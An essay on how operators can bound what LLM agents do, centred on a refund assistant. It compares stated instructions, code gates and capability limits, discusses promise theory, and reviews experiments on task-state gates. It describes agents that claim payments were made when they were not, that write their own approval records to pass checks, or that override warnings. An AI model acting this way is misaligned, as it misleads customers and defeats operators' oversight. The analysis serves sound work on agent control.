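# Can an autonomous AI agent be required to comply? What stated expectations, output checks and refusal handling can and cannot assure

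## What does it mean to require something of an autonomous agent?

An autonomous AI agent is a software system that chooses its own next actions while it works on a task. Most agents today use a large language model to make these choices. Companies use agents to write code, operate web browsers and deal with customers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and uses the term only for systems whose model controls the workflow, including recognising when the work is complete.

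People can rely on ordinary software because a programmer wrote down each step and a tester can check that the code carries it out. They can't rely on a language model in the same way, because its behaviour varies between runs and text that it reads, such as a customer's email or a web page, can redirect it. Operators respond with three mechanisms. A declared expectation is an instruction, output format or contract that specifies what the agent should do or return. Output validation is a check on what the agent produced before anything relies on it. Refusal handling is a procedure, settled in advance, for when the agent openly declines. Whether any of these *requires* the agent to do something depends on what the word means and on how agents run.

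### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent can do more than that only because a surrounding program reads the model's output and acts on it. The cycle goes like this:

1. The program assembles a context: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments (pay this refund, on this order, for this amount).
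3. If the output is a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the context.
4. The program sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and counts the program surrounding the model as part of the agent. For questions about compliance, it is more useful to define the agent as whatever chooses the actions. Its environment is then everything outside it that relies on it or acts on it, including the surrounding program, the tools, other agents and people. The operator writes the surrounding program and can inspect it line by line, but nobody can inspect the model's choices that way.

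The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the task is complete. In Bolin's example of a closing message, the agent announces that it has added a file, and this message would end the turn even if the file did not exist. In Anthropic's version, the loop also ends when the output hits a length limit or the model refuses, and the application has to find out which of these happened.

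The environment can act on the loop at several points. Before the model runs, the program decides what goes into the context and which tools to offer, and it can decline to call the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes input checks that stop disallowed requests in this way. Once the model proposes an action, a gate, which is a mechanism between the agent and its tools, can allow, block or replace the action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes one way to build a gate, in which the developer registers a function that runs on each proposed tool call and can allow it, deny it, ask a person to decide, postpone it or rewrite its arguments. If several functions disagree, a denial overrides the other decisions. After the tool runs, the program can replace the result before the model reads it, and it can check the final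 answer before anyone receives it.

These interventions can block an action only if the operator's code runs between the agent's proposal and its effect. Anthropic warns that a function running in the background cannot block anything, because the agent has already moved on. By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs its guardrails alongside the main agent and raises an error if one finds a breach, so a slow check could, in principle, finish after a payment has gone out. Where a tool runs also matters. Developer-defined tools run in the developer's own program, but Anthropic runs some others, such as web search, on its own servers, and those have usually finished by the time the developer's program sees the call. In a chain of several agents, OpenAI's output checks run only on the last one, while its tool checks run on every call to the tool they are attached to.

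### A refund assistant with three rules

OpenAI offers refund approval as a typical job for an agent, since it involves exceptions and judgement, and also lists the authorising of large refunds among the actions that a person should oversee until the agent has earned confidence. So take a shop with a refund assistant. The assistant can look up orders, ask a supervisor for approval, pay refunds, write to the customer and close the session. The shop has three rules for it:

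- **R1:** No refund above 200 euros without a recorded approval.
- **R2:** The assistant pays every approved refund before the session closes.
- **R3:** The reason that the assistant gives the customer is true.

R1 is a prohibition, so an assistant that never does anything complies with it. R2 requires an action, so the same idle assistant breaks it as soon as a session with an approved refund closes. R3 requires judgement. The program can look up the date if the assistant writes that the parcel came back after the return window, but the order record has no field to check against if it writes that the damage "is consistent with normal wear".

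What could the shop mean by saying that the assistant *is required* to get approval under R1? It could mean that somebody has stated a duty. The instructions contain the rule, and from then on there is a standard by which an unapproved payment counts as a breach. Stating the duty takes no options away from the assistant. Whether the rule has any grip depends on how reliably the model follows what it reads. (Promise theory, an account of cooperation among autonomous components, goes further and holds that no outside party can create an obligation for an agent at all.)

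The shop could also mean that a breach has consequences. The program reverses the payment, ends the session or takes the payment tool away. Human employees often follow rules because they foresee dismissal and want to avoid it. A consequence can deter a language model only if the model knows of it and chooses differently as a result. Within a session, the model can learn of the consequence only by reading about it in its context, where the threat is one more sentence in the instructions. Developers can retrain a model on its past breaches, but this changes later sessions and doesn't reverse the payment already made. The consequence can still help repair the harm, but that is different from preventing the breach.

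Or the shop could mean that the assistant has no way to make the payment. This doesn't depend on the assistant's understanding or goodwill. It also isn't what "require" usually means, since nobody would say that a locked till *requires* the cashier to be honest. But an operator who mainly wants the money to stay in the account may not care whether the word fits.

### Three levels of assurance

Software engineers have a ranking that covers much of the same ground. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, who surveyed 496 places where agent programs call a language model, give every constraint an assurance level according to how strongly the program makes it hold. A prompt-only constraint is one that the program states to the model and never verifies. A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests, rejecting or repairing whatever violates it. A capability-bound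 constraint holds because that part of the system lacks the means to violate it. What orders the levels is who can break the constraint, and R1 shows the difference well:

| Level | R1 at this level | What can break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-only | The instructions tell the assistant to get approval before it refunds more than 200 euros | An error by the model, or injected text that tells it otherwise |
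| Code-checked | The program looks up the approval before it runs the payment tool, and rejects the call if there is none | A bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | The assistant's payment tool cannot pay out more than 200 euros on an order; a separate service that the assistant cannot reach pays larger refunds once a supervisor approves | Nothing that the assistant does |

Weng and colleagues write that a capability-bound constraint does not fail at all. That is true by definition, but the limit the operator built may not be the rule the operator had in mind. A cap on each payment, with no cap on the total for an order, is a real capability limit, but it isn't R1. The code check has a similar weakness. It is only as reliable as the approval record, and if the assistant can write to that record, the program may be checking the payment against an approval the assistant wrote itself. Both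 are mistakes by the shop, which can find and fix them without the assistant's help. At the prompt-only level, the operator has no comparable fix and can only reword the instruction and hope the assistant follows it.

The levels do not map neatly onto the senses of "require". Prompt-only is a stated duty and capability-bound is impossibility, but code sits awkwardly between them. A check that runs before the payment makes an unapproved payment impossible for as long as the check is correct. A nightly audit of the day's payments is also code, perhaps the very same code, and it can only attach consequences. (In the scheme of Weng and colleagues, checks on a reply come before anything uses it, so the audit would not count as a check on the payment.)

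A limit can also appear at two levels at once, as text the agent reads and as a barrier that restricts what it can do. Bolin reports that the context in Codex includes a message describing the sandbox, a confined area in which the agent's shell commands run. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. A reader who saw only the message could easily overestimate how much of the agent's conduct the sandbox restricts.

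### What can come back from a request

Suppose a supervisor has approved a refund of 350 euros and the program hands the case to the assistant. The assistant complies if it pays the money and gives the customer a true reason. If it gives a reason that contradicts the order record, the violation is visible if a check catches it and unnoticed if the reason passes every check. The assistant refuses if it openly states that it will not process the case. An omission is a required act that the agent does not perform, whether or not it says so. For example, the assistant may close the session without calling the payment tool, perhaps after a friendly message that the money is on its way.

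These outcomes can overlap. An assistant that refuses to pay an approved refund and closes the session has also omitted the payment, and if nobody detects the omission, it is an unnoticed violation of R2. Refusal is still worth treating separately because it gives the environment a signal to act on while there is time. A refusal is also not always a fault. If the refund had not been approved, R1 would have required the assistant to decline to pay the 350 euros. Whether a violation is noticed depends on the environment's checks as much as on the agent, so a better check makes previously unnoticed violations visible even if the assistant behaves the same way.

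*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which proposes a way to write behaviour contracts but reports no controlled experiment, instead puts every run into one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention and correct resolution. These classes usefully separate an agent that declines because it lacks evidence or authority from one that declines despite having both. They don't distinguish noticed from unnoticed breaches, presumably because they are used to grade runs against a contract, and a grader can only classify a breach it has noticed. A program in the middle of a session may miss the breach. The paper also distinguishes abstaining because evidence is missing, escalating to a responsible person, and asking the caller to clear up an ambiguity. A badly designed program might log all three simply as the agent not doing the task.

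Weng and colleagues found that STORM, a research agent, has a check that asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and treats any reply that doesn't start with "No" as approval, so a topic passes even if the model refuses to answer.

### Safety, liveness and the question

Theorists of program correctness sort rules by the point at which a violation shows. Write a session as a sequence of events $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$. R1 then says:

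$$\text{if } e_i = \text{pay}(r, x) \text{ with } x > 200, \text{ then } e_j = \text{approve}(r) \text{ for some } j < i.$$

If the assistant breaks R1, it does so at a specific event $e_i$, and no later event can undo the breach. R1 is therefore a *safety property*, a rule whose every violation occurs at some finite point, after which nothing can restore compliance. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happen. No finite sequence of events can violate it, because the required event could still come next. "The assistant eventually pays every approved refund" is a liveness property, so a thousand idle steps after an approval do not violate it, even though the payment is late.

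R2 contains that liveness property and adds a deadline. If the session closes after the approval but before the payment, the breach is evident at that moment, so R2 as a whole is a safety property by the strict definition. The deadline makes a missing payment detectable, but it doesn't ensure that the payment is made.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety property" more loosely, to mean any formula in temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order of events) that can be evaluated over an agent's finite plan. This would include the payment rule even without its deadline, because by the end of the plan the payment has either happened or not. The paper also defines a *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while the property holds. The idle assistant that never breaks R1 scores zero on this measure.

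R3 also has the form of a safety property, since the assistant breaches it as soon as it sends a false reason. It is difficult to check in a different way, because the program can detect exactly when the message is sent but may have no way to tell whether it violates R3.

The environment excludes an outcome *without the agent's cooperation* if that outcome cannot occur no matter what text the model produces, even if the text is mistaken or planted by someone else. An assistant that has asked for approval in ten thousand consecutive sessions does not meet this standard. Its record may still support a weaker assurance, in the form of a justified bound on how often it breaks the rule, with the assumptions stated. The question about compliance is then which of four outcomes (visible violation, unnoticed violation, refusal and omission) the environment can exclude in the strict sense, and for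 which kinds of rule. It would have to exclude all four for compliance to be the only outcome left.

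## Why does promise theory hold that no agent can be obliged from outside?

Promise theory grew out of a practical problem in running data centres. In 1993 Mark Burgess started CFEngine, a program that keeps large numbers of computers in the configuration their administrators want. Each computer runs its own copy, which compares the machine with a written policy and corrects any differences. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) dates the theory to 2004 and describes it as a reaction to control theory and deontic logic (the logic of obligation), which had led engineers to model remote machines as if commands always took effect. But a machine may be offline, overloaded or set up differently from what the administrator supposes, and repeating the command doesn't help.

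Promise theory defines "agent" and "promise" broadly. An agent is anything that can change or act independently, and the examples in Bergstra and Burgess's *Promise Theory* (2019) include an electron, a bus and a can of soup. A promise is an agent's stated intention about its own behaviour that nobody has verified yet. Making one doesn't require a mind, so a resistor whose coloured bands mark it as 500 ohms, give or take 5 per cent, makes a promise in this sense. In *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), a promise is neither a guarantee nor an obligation.

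Promise theory holds that no agent can be obliged from outside because it defines autonomous agents that way. Its central tenet is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A supervisor can promise to review a refund but can't promise that the assistant will pay it. The book defines an *imposition* as an attempt to induce cooperation in an agent that has not promised to accept it, and an obligation as an imposition with a penalty attached. It then states that, "by definition", only an autonomous agent's own decision can bind it. How useful this definition is for a refund assistant depends on what follows from it and on whether a piece of software fits it.

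### Offers, acceptances and what they have in common

An arrow with a plus sign stands for an offer and one with a minus sign for an acceptance. If the surrounding program $P$ sends the assistant $A$ a set of instructions $b_P$, and the assistant accepts a set $b_A$, then

$$P \xrightarrow{+b_P} A, \qquad A \xrightarrow{-b_A} P, \qquad \text{and what passes between them is } b_P \cap b_A.$$

Suppose the program asks for five behaviours: look up the order, get approval above 200 euros, pay approved refunds before closing, give a true reason, and phone the customer if a payment fails. The assistant cannot make phone calls, so it accepts only the first four. The shop can expect only the four behaviours in the overlap, although the instructions list five. Even these are not guaranteed, because an agent can break a promise.

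Offer and acceptance can also differ within a single rule. Suppose the shop means 200 euros per order and the assistant takes it to mean 200 euros per payment. The overlap then covers a single payment of 350 euros but not three payments of 150 euros on the same order. Burgess traces such gaps to language, because each agent interprets words in its own way. Even two agents that run on the same language model can read a sentence differently, because each reads it in its own context. A small vocabulary reduces the problem but limits what the agents can express. A payment call with an order number and an amount leaves little to interpret, while the reason given to a customer can be almost any sentence.

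Promises can also carry conditions. The promise to pay once there is an approval looks like this:

$$A \xrightarrow{+\text{pay}\,\mid\,\text{approval}} P$$

In *Promise Theory*, a conditional promise is empty when its condition is false. The promise to pay approved refunds therefore covers R2 (apart from the deadline) but not R1, since an assistant that pays 350 euros without approval has not broken it. R1 needs a separate promise not to pay more than 200 euros without approval. A shop that writes "pay the refund once the supervisor approves it" could easily think it has stated both rules.

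Somebody also has to report whether the condition holds. If the supervisor tells the assistant and the assistant tells the payment service, the payment service has only the assistant's promise that an approval exists, not the supervisor's. That is a poor basis for R1, and the payment service would need to hear from the supervisor directly. Burgess calculates that the number of promises needed for full assurance through a chain of intermediaries grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, because every party has to make promises to every other.

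### Why commands need a prior acceptance

Burgess compares an imposition to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. The other person may not be looking, and may have no reason to catch it. Commands often work, but Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, argue that they are most plausible where the receiver has promised in advance to accept a large enough class of them. The shop's payment tool is an example, since its developer built it to run any well-formed call. A language model also accepts commands in advance, because its developer trained it to follow instructions, but the class it accepts is much vaguer. In Burgess's notation for such exchanges, a person imposes a request, the machine accepts requests that its policy covers, and its response depends on both.

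*Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory*, Burgess's own introduction, last updated in 2022, gives the chance that an agent honours an imposition within the expected time as "at best 50/50", while for promises it can rise to 100 per cent. It includes no derivation or measurements to support these figures. They would tell the shop little in any case, because a model trained to follow instructions has already accepted many of them and so falls under the figure for promises.

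A deeper problem with the claim that commands work only on agents that have promised to accept them is that no observation could count against it. *Promise Theory* explains even the collision of two billiard balls by their prior promises to repel each other, and it recommends positing promises to replace impositions with equivalent voluntary behaviour. Any command that succeeds is then taken as proof that the agent had accepted it. The claim is more useful as a question for the shop to ask about each instruction: has this agent accepted instructions of this kind, and how do we know?

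Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, hold that obligations are "far from being a reliable tool for ensuring compliance". One reason is that obligations come from scattered sources. Under the shop's instructions, the assistant must wait for approval, but the supervisor has left a note never to keep a customer waiting, and the customer demands the money today. The assistant can't reconcile these demands without consulting everyone who made them. A promise comes from a single agent, which has the information and self-control to settle conflicts among its own promises. The other reason is that whoever imposes an obligation can't know whether the agent has committed itself to obeying. Bergstra and Burgess recommend obtaining a promise from the agent and persuading it to treat the promise as a commitment, meaning an intention it really holds.

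This is convincing as a comparison, because a promise is evidence from the agent itself about its intentions, while an obligation is evidence only about what somebody else wants. But relying on promises for compliance leaves the problem it was meant to solve, since the shop still can't see whether the agent is committed. The theory treats the inside of an agent as hidden, and the same paper describes deceptive promises, in which an agent announces one intention and holds an incompatible one. The claim that the agent can settle its own conflicts also assumes a coherent agent, but a language model that has accepted two incompatible instructions may follow either.

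### The receiver decides

If influence depends on acceptance, the receiver ultimately determines the outcome. Burgess calls this the *Downstream Principle*. He grants that prompts look like commands, but reads them as "a vague bounding constraint on expectations". In writing one, the writer agrees to take some part of what the model is already configured to offer. A longer prompt can narrow the range, but each added sentence may also introduce a contradiction.

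This reading is right that an instruction can't supply a disposition the model lacks, but it underestimates prompts, because a model can follow a newly invented rule. "What the model is already configured to offer" therefore has to include a general readiness to follow new rules, which means the phrase excludes very little in advance. The shop still has to observe the assistant to find out which of the shop's rules it follows.

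The principle applies to the assistant's own requests as well. The payment service is downstream of the assistant and can turn its calls down, which is the theory's own case for a gate. More generally, a receiver that depends on an unreliable supplier can line up a second one or check the first more often. Burgess offers a formula for the rate of checking:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(V_R - V_S - \text{risk})}{\rho}}$$

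Here $V_S$ is the receiver's assessment of the supplier's effort to deliver, $V_R$ is the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting, and $\rho$ is a scaling factor. The receiver checks more as its trust falls and less as it accepts more risk. But the formula rests on an analogy with energy in physics, and its units are arbitrary, so the shop can't use it to calculate how many refunds to audit in a day.

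### Reliability by repeated correction

CFEngine had to produce dependable results without assuming that any single command would succeed. Its method was *convergence*. The administrator describes the state the machine should be in, and the software moves the machine towards that state again and again. Write $q$ for any starting state, $q_\pi$ for the promised one and $\hat\pi$ for one pass of the software:

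$$\hat\pi(q) = q_\pi, \qquad \hat\pi(q_\pi) = q_\pi.$$

The first equation means that a pass brings the machine to the promised state from any starting state. The second means that a further pass changes nothing, so it is always safe to run another. "The file contains this line exactly once" converges, whereas "Add this line to the file" does not, because running it twice leaves two copies. *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory* compares the desired state to the picture of a cake in a cookbook, as opposed to the recipe.

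R2 suits this method well. On every pass, the program compares the approved refunds with the payments made and has the missing ones paid. If something crashes halfway, the next pass handles the rest. Each pass must check which payments have already gone out, or the customer will receive 350 euros twice. Repetition helps even if the assistant makes the payments itself. If it skips one in ten, independently each time, three passes leave one in a thousand unpaid. But an assistant that has misread an order will probably misread it on the next pass too, and then the passes are not independent.

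R1 and R3 are different because clawing back an unapproved payment doesn't undo the breach, and a customer who has read a false reason may already have acted on it. So Burgess overstates his case when he calls convergent outcomes the only plausible safeguard for safety-critical goals. Elsewhere in the same paper he prefers prevention because mischief is hard to undo. CFEngine also relied on a policy language designed to have these fixed points. Ordinary prose has no such property, and sending a model the same prompt again can disturb a case that was already settled.

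### Software with an owner

Calling software autonomous seems at odds with the fact that somebody owns it. Owners can retrain a model, rewrite the program around it or switch it off, and the model cannot stop them. Did Burgess discover that such systems are autonomous, or did he assume it?

That no agent can be obliged from outside is an assumption of promise theory, and the theory's main texts are fairly open about this. *Promise Theory* describes autonomy as "the assumption that agents cannot be coerced into making promises", and Bergstra and Burgess's 2008 paper refers to components as "axiomatically autonomous". The book also concedes that the assumption would not hold against overwhelming force. It explains that programmable agents need somebody to program them to keep suitable promises, and it counts this as voluntary cooperation too. In that usage, a program would be cooperating voluntarily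 even if its owner determined everything it did.

Burgess's April 2026 paper sometimes reads as if autonomy were a finding. It calls autonomy the base state of any operational entity and presents CFEngine's worldwide use as proof that autonomous agents can work on a massive scale. CFEngine's success shows that administrators can run machines without directing each step, not that they had lost the power to log in and change a machine by hand.

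The owner has real powers over the assistant, but they affect the three rules differently. Switching the assistant off secures R1 but gives up R2. Rewriting the surrounding program changes what happens to the model's output but leaves the choice of output to the model. Retraining affects that choice, but the shop must then observe the new model to learn its dispositions again. A shop that rents its model from a developer may not be able to retrain it.

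Much of promise theory still holds if autonomy is only an assumption. During a session, an instruction affects the assistant's conduct only through the model's processing of it, and the shop can't inspect that processing to confirm that the assistant will follow the instruction. This is true even though somebody owns the model, and it would be true if the model had no will at all. The theory's practical advice therefore still applies, which is not to rely on behaviour that the agent has given no sign of accepting and to plan for the promise to fail.

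Even if promise theory is right, someone outside the agent can still settle the outcome. The theory is about inducing behaviour, and an operator who removes the payment tool doesn't need to induce anything. An agent can also still be under an obligation. In law and everyday speech, a debtor who has decided not to pay still owes the money. Promise theory treats obligation as a kind of pressure and leaves out obligation as a standard. The shop can use that standard to call an unapproved payment a breach, whatever the assistant accepted.

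### Impossible or punished

Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems, in which software agents interact under explicit rules, start from that standard and ask how a system can uphold it. They distinguish *regimentation*, which makes a breach impossible, from *enforcement*, which leaves a breach possible but detects and punishes it. For example, a car park can regiment payment with a barrier or enforce it with fines.

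Most of promise theorists' criticism of obligations doesn't apply to regimentation, because regimentation doesn't rely on consent. The barrier stops even drivers who never agreed to the tariff. Its weakness is that it is made for prohibitions, so it can block an unapproved payment but can't make an assistant that refuses to pay issue an approved one. The shop would have to pay the refund another way, without relying on the assistant's compliance.

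Enforcement does try to move the agent. In the simplest model of deterrence, an agent keeps a rule if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by breaking it:

$$p \cdot s > g,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $s$ the cost of the penalty to the agent and $g$ the gain. Promise theory can express the threat without breaking its own tenet, as the shop's conditional promise about its own conduct: if you breach the rule, we will impose the penalty. Bergstra and Burgess state that penalties play no role in voluntary cooperation, but the first imposition on their list of examples is a demand for 50 bitcoins, backed by the threat of an attack on the victim's websites. A threat of that kind works only on someone who has websites to lose.

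The refund assistant has no money or job to lose, and its session is about to end anyway. If the penalty $s$ is zero, the inequality fails for every detection probability $p$, so better detection adds no deterrence. Many breaches will also be mistakes, which bring the assistant no gain and involve no decision that a penalty could influence. A threat in the instructions may still affect the model's behavior, but it would work just as well if nobody could carry it out. *Promise Theory* similarly recommends economic incentives for people and programming for programmable agents. The people and companies behind the assistant do have something to lose, so a sanction on them can change what they build.

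### Who answers for a broken promise?

The downstream principle is also a claim about blame. If a supplier breaks a promise, Burgess writes, the receiver has only its own policy to blame, because it could have found a second supplier or planned for the failure. He applied this to the law in August 2026, after reports of AI agents escaping containment and gaining unauthorised access. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) treats the language model and the program around it as separate agents. The model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, the surrounding program for acting on the reply, and each tool for allowing access. The owner has the "ultimate responsibility" for its agents, and the end user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. Terms and conditions pass the risk of use to the user and leave the provider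 responsible for little more than serious bugs.

This gives a sensible answer for a breach of R1. The shop chose the model, connected it to the payment tool and ran the call, and the shop lost money.

R3 is harder. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the guarantee excludes the damage, and the customer pays for a repair. Under the principle, the customer is responsible because they are furthest downstream. Burgess's April paper ties causal responsibility to the freedom to obtain the promised service elsewhere, but no other supplier can tell a customer why this shop turned down a refund. He accepts that a client without alternatives has given up its independence, but still holds it responsible because nobody forced it to use the service. A court would more likely ask whether the shop owed the customer an accurate answer and whether it took reasonable care. In many countries,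 consumer law also limits what a business can disclaim in its terms.

Burgess's August paper leaves room for such questions by allowing that negligence may shift the balance of blame, whether the negligent party made the offer or accepted it. This is a large concession, because negligence means failing to take care that one had a duty to take, and a theory that sets out to do without obligations can't explain where that duty comes from. It also puts part of the blame back on the provider, although the same paper warns that attempts to blame the provider are "bound to end in frustration and conflict". The April paper separates causal responsibility from moral responsibility and leaves the second to norms and law. Given that distinction, the principle is good advice about where a check can still act, which is with the party about to rely on a result, but a poor rule for deciding who should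 be liable.

Burgess also regards legal authority as a convention that rests on voluntary compliance. This is partly right, since a judgment has no effect unless bailiffs and banks carry it out. But they can take money from a debtor's account without the debtor's agreement. Authority may therefore depend on widespread acceptance without depending on acceptance by the party it compels.

He can imagine an AI agent counting first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. A refund assistant has no bank account from which to seize money, so a customer who wants compensation has to claim against the shop or its suppliers, who are also the ones who can change what the assistant is able to do.

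## How far does stating an expectation get?

The shop can't see inside the model, so it can only find out how well an instruction works by measuring. A stated rule can fail in two ways. The assistant may break a clear rule, for example by paying 350 euros when the instructions tell it to wait for approval. Or it may follow the rule but miss its purpose. An assistant that never asks a supervisor for approval never has an approved refund to pay, so it complies with R1 and R2 while turning away every customer with a large claim.

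### One project, four ways to inform the agent

Most tests of agents measure a whole system, so a good score can't show whether the instructions or the code around the model produced it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) separates the two by keeping the model, the rules and the conversations the same and changing only how strongly the state of the task acts on the agent.

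The agent in their experiment runs a purchasing project. A brief lists the steps, such as asking suppliers for quotes and selecting a vendor, and specifies which steps depend on others. The user then asks for steps over 44 turns, often out of order, and revises the plan halfway through. According to the brief, each step happens only once unless the user explicitly orders a redo. Zhang and colleagues represent the state of the project as a *task-state machine*:

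$$G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha)$$

Here $V$ is the set of steps and $E$ the set of dependencies between them. The function $\sigma$ gives each step a status (to do, blocked, done or cancelled), and $\alpha$ contains the finished steps that the user has authorised the agent to repeat. A step counts as done only when there is a receipt for it, so the agent's claim to have done it doesn't change its status. The agent should carry out a ready step exactly once, confirm a finished one without repeating it, and decline a blocked or cancelled one.

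Every conversation contains traps: two requests for blocked steps, two requests for finished steps worded as if they were new, and a question about the cancelled step. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes in all 44 turns. This standard is severe, but a single duplicate refund loses the shop money however well the other turns went. A program scores the episodes by matching codes exactly, so the results don't depend on another model's grading.

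The table shows the share of flawless episodes on ten-step projects, with each figure based on 128 episodes. Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B are openly available language models.

| What acts on the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript: the brief and the conversation so far | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist: an accurate list of every step's status, shown each turn | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
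| Directive: one line on what to do about the requested step | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement: the directive, plus a gate that refuses bookings the status rules out | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The checklist did worse than the directive even though its information was more accurate. The checklist came from the experimenters' error-free record, while the directive came from a record that the agent's model had compiled from the brief, which contained mistakes. In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again under a new work-order number. The agent remarked that the step was marked as done on the checklist, then booked it a second time.

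To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replayed such moments from the transcript condition and changed one thing at a time. Qwen3-235B repeated the finished step in 21 per cent of replies. An accurate checklist in the user's message cut this to 10 per cent, but the same checklist in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) made no difference. An instruction not to repeat the step cut the rate to 1 per cent in the user's message and to 9 per cent in the system prompt. Both the checklist and the instruction were therefore less effective in the system prompt, which is where most operators put their rules.

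In most of the repeated bookings, the agent had checked that the step's prerequisites were complete but never mentioned that the step itself was already done. It treated the new request as an instruction to book again. A refund assistant with this habit would confirm that the order exists and the approval is on file, then issue the refund again.

The agents did better with a record they wrote themselves. Qwen3-235B completed 70 per cent of episodes without error when it had to keep its own status list, which nobody verified, against 55 per cent with the accurate checklist. A promise theorist could take this as support, since an agent's own statement seems to influence it more than somebody else's. But almost all the remaining repeated bookings were of steps the agent's own list already marked as done, and the ranking reversed on a different test, described below.

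### What reasoning adds

Letting Qwen3-235B reason before each reply raised the transcript score from 0.38 to 0.80 on ten-step projects, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on fifteen-step projects with more dependencies. With reasoning, the difference between directives and enforcement was too small to distinguish from chance, so a team that tested only a reasoning model could reasonably ask whether it needed the gate. However, when the agent had only the brief and the conversation, it still made a mistake in at least one episode in five on average.

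Reasoning also doesn't supply a rule that nobody has stated. When Zhang and colleagues left out the brief's sentence about doing each step once and used a slightly different set of traps, Qwen3-235B scored only 0.29 despite its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 episodes when it reasoned without the sentence and all 32 with it. When it didn't reason, adding the sentence raised the number completed from 4 to 11. One clear sentence can therefore help a capable model that reasons a great deal, although 32 episodes are a small sample.

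The main scores probably make agents look somewhat worse than they were, because the scoring program counted some refusals as bookings. This happened when an agent declined to repeat a step but cited the step's code and the new work-order number. If such replies count as refusals, the four scores for Qwen3-235B without reasoning become 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. Their order stays the same, but showing an accurate record is considerably more effective than the main scores indicate, and the advantage of enforcement over directives is no longer statistically reliable.

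### What the gate's score measures

The agent's score of 0.98 behind the gate does not measure its obedience. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a trivial program that tries to book every request, whatever the status of the step. It scored 0.99 behind the gate because the gate rejected every request that should not have been booked.

The score depends on whether the gate's record is right. When the experimenters planted errors in the record, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with slightly less than one error per episode, to 0.41 with about two, and to 0.06 with six or seven. When they planted none, most of the remaining errors were omissions, which a gate can't prevent. In about half of these, the record had wrongly marked a step as blocked.

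The gate also depends on identifying which step the user is asking for. In the experiment, a separate call to the model, the *matcher*, did this. It was almost perfect on the standard wording. When another model reworded the requests, the matcher still got nearly 98 per cent of them right, but success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives. The transcript and checklist scores hardly changed, since there the agent read the user's words directly. The matcher's small error rate had such a large effect because each episode has 44 turns and a single wrong directive is enough to make it fail.

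For R1, the shop can avoid most of this. The payment call already contains an order number, which identifies the refund, and the record is a table of approvals. The shop still has to tell the assistant what the gate did. In the experiment, the agent normally learned of a refused booking only on the next turn. With the smaller model, 70 of the 86 replies that accompanied a refused booking read as though the work was complete. A notice in the same turn eliminated such replies. Without one, the shop's gate could uphold R1 but cause a breach of R3, because the assistant would tell the customer that the money was on its way.

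### Airline bookings and a simulated week

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gate on two tests designed by other researchers. In τ²-bench, an agent deals with customers played by another model, and a program checks the resulting database. The airline version resembles the refund shop because the policy document warns that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent has to apply them.

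The experimenters had the model turn the policy into 16 rules for refusing changes to a booking. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, the gate raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 0.39 to 0.54. In the same 100 episodes, the share with at least one wrong change to the database fell from 54 to 35 per cent. Showing the agent which rules applied also improved task completion (0.52), as did a warning that the agent could override by repeating the call (0.49). These three scores are too close to rank. Forbidden changes went through 26 times without help, 4 times with the rules on display, 8 times with the warning and never with the gate. The gate's result is less impressive than it looks, because the same rules were used to block forbidden changes and to count them. The agent typically overrode a warning when the simulated customer kept pressing.

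The gate made no measurable difference with Qwen3.6-35B. This smaller model attempted a forbidden change in only 7 of 200 episodes, and most of its mistakes were wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes the policy allowed. A gate for R1 would also miss the error if the assistant paid an approved refund on the wrong order.

The airline result also depended on two corrections that Zhang and colleagues made to the rules after comparing them with the benchmark's own solutions. When they had the model compile the policy again without these corrections, the new rules would have blocked 10 of 49 correct actions, mostly because the model had interpreted one part of the policy too strictly. An operator without worked solutions to compare against might not notice such errors.

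PM-Bench gives an agent about 80 things to remember over a simulated week. The agent must act on each one when its cue appears, which may be a remark in a short scene, a time on a clock or a signal that it has to look up. No record can show whether a remark in a scene is the cue for a particular errand, so the gate had to rely on the matcher's judgement.

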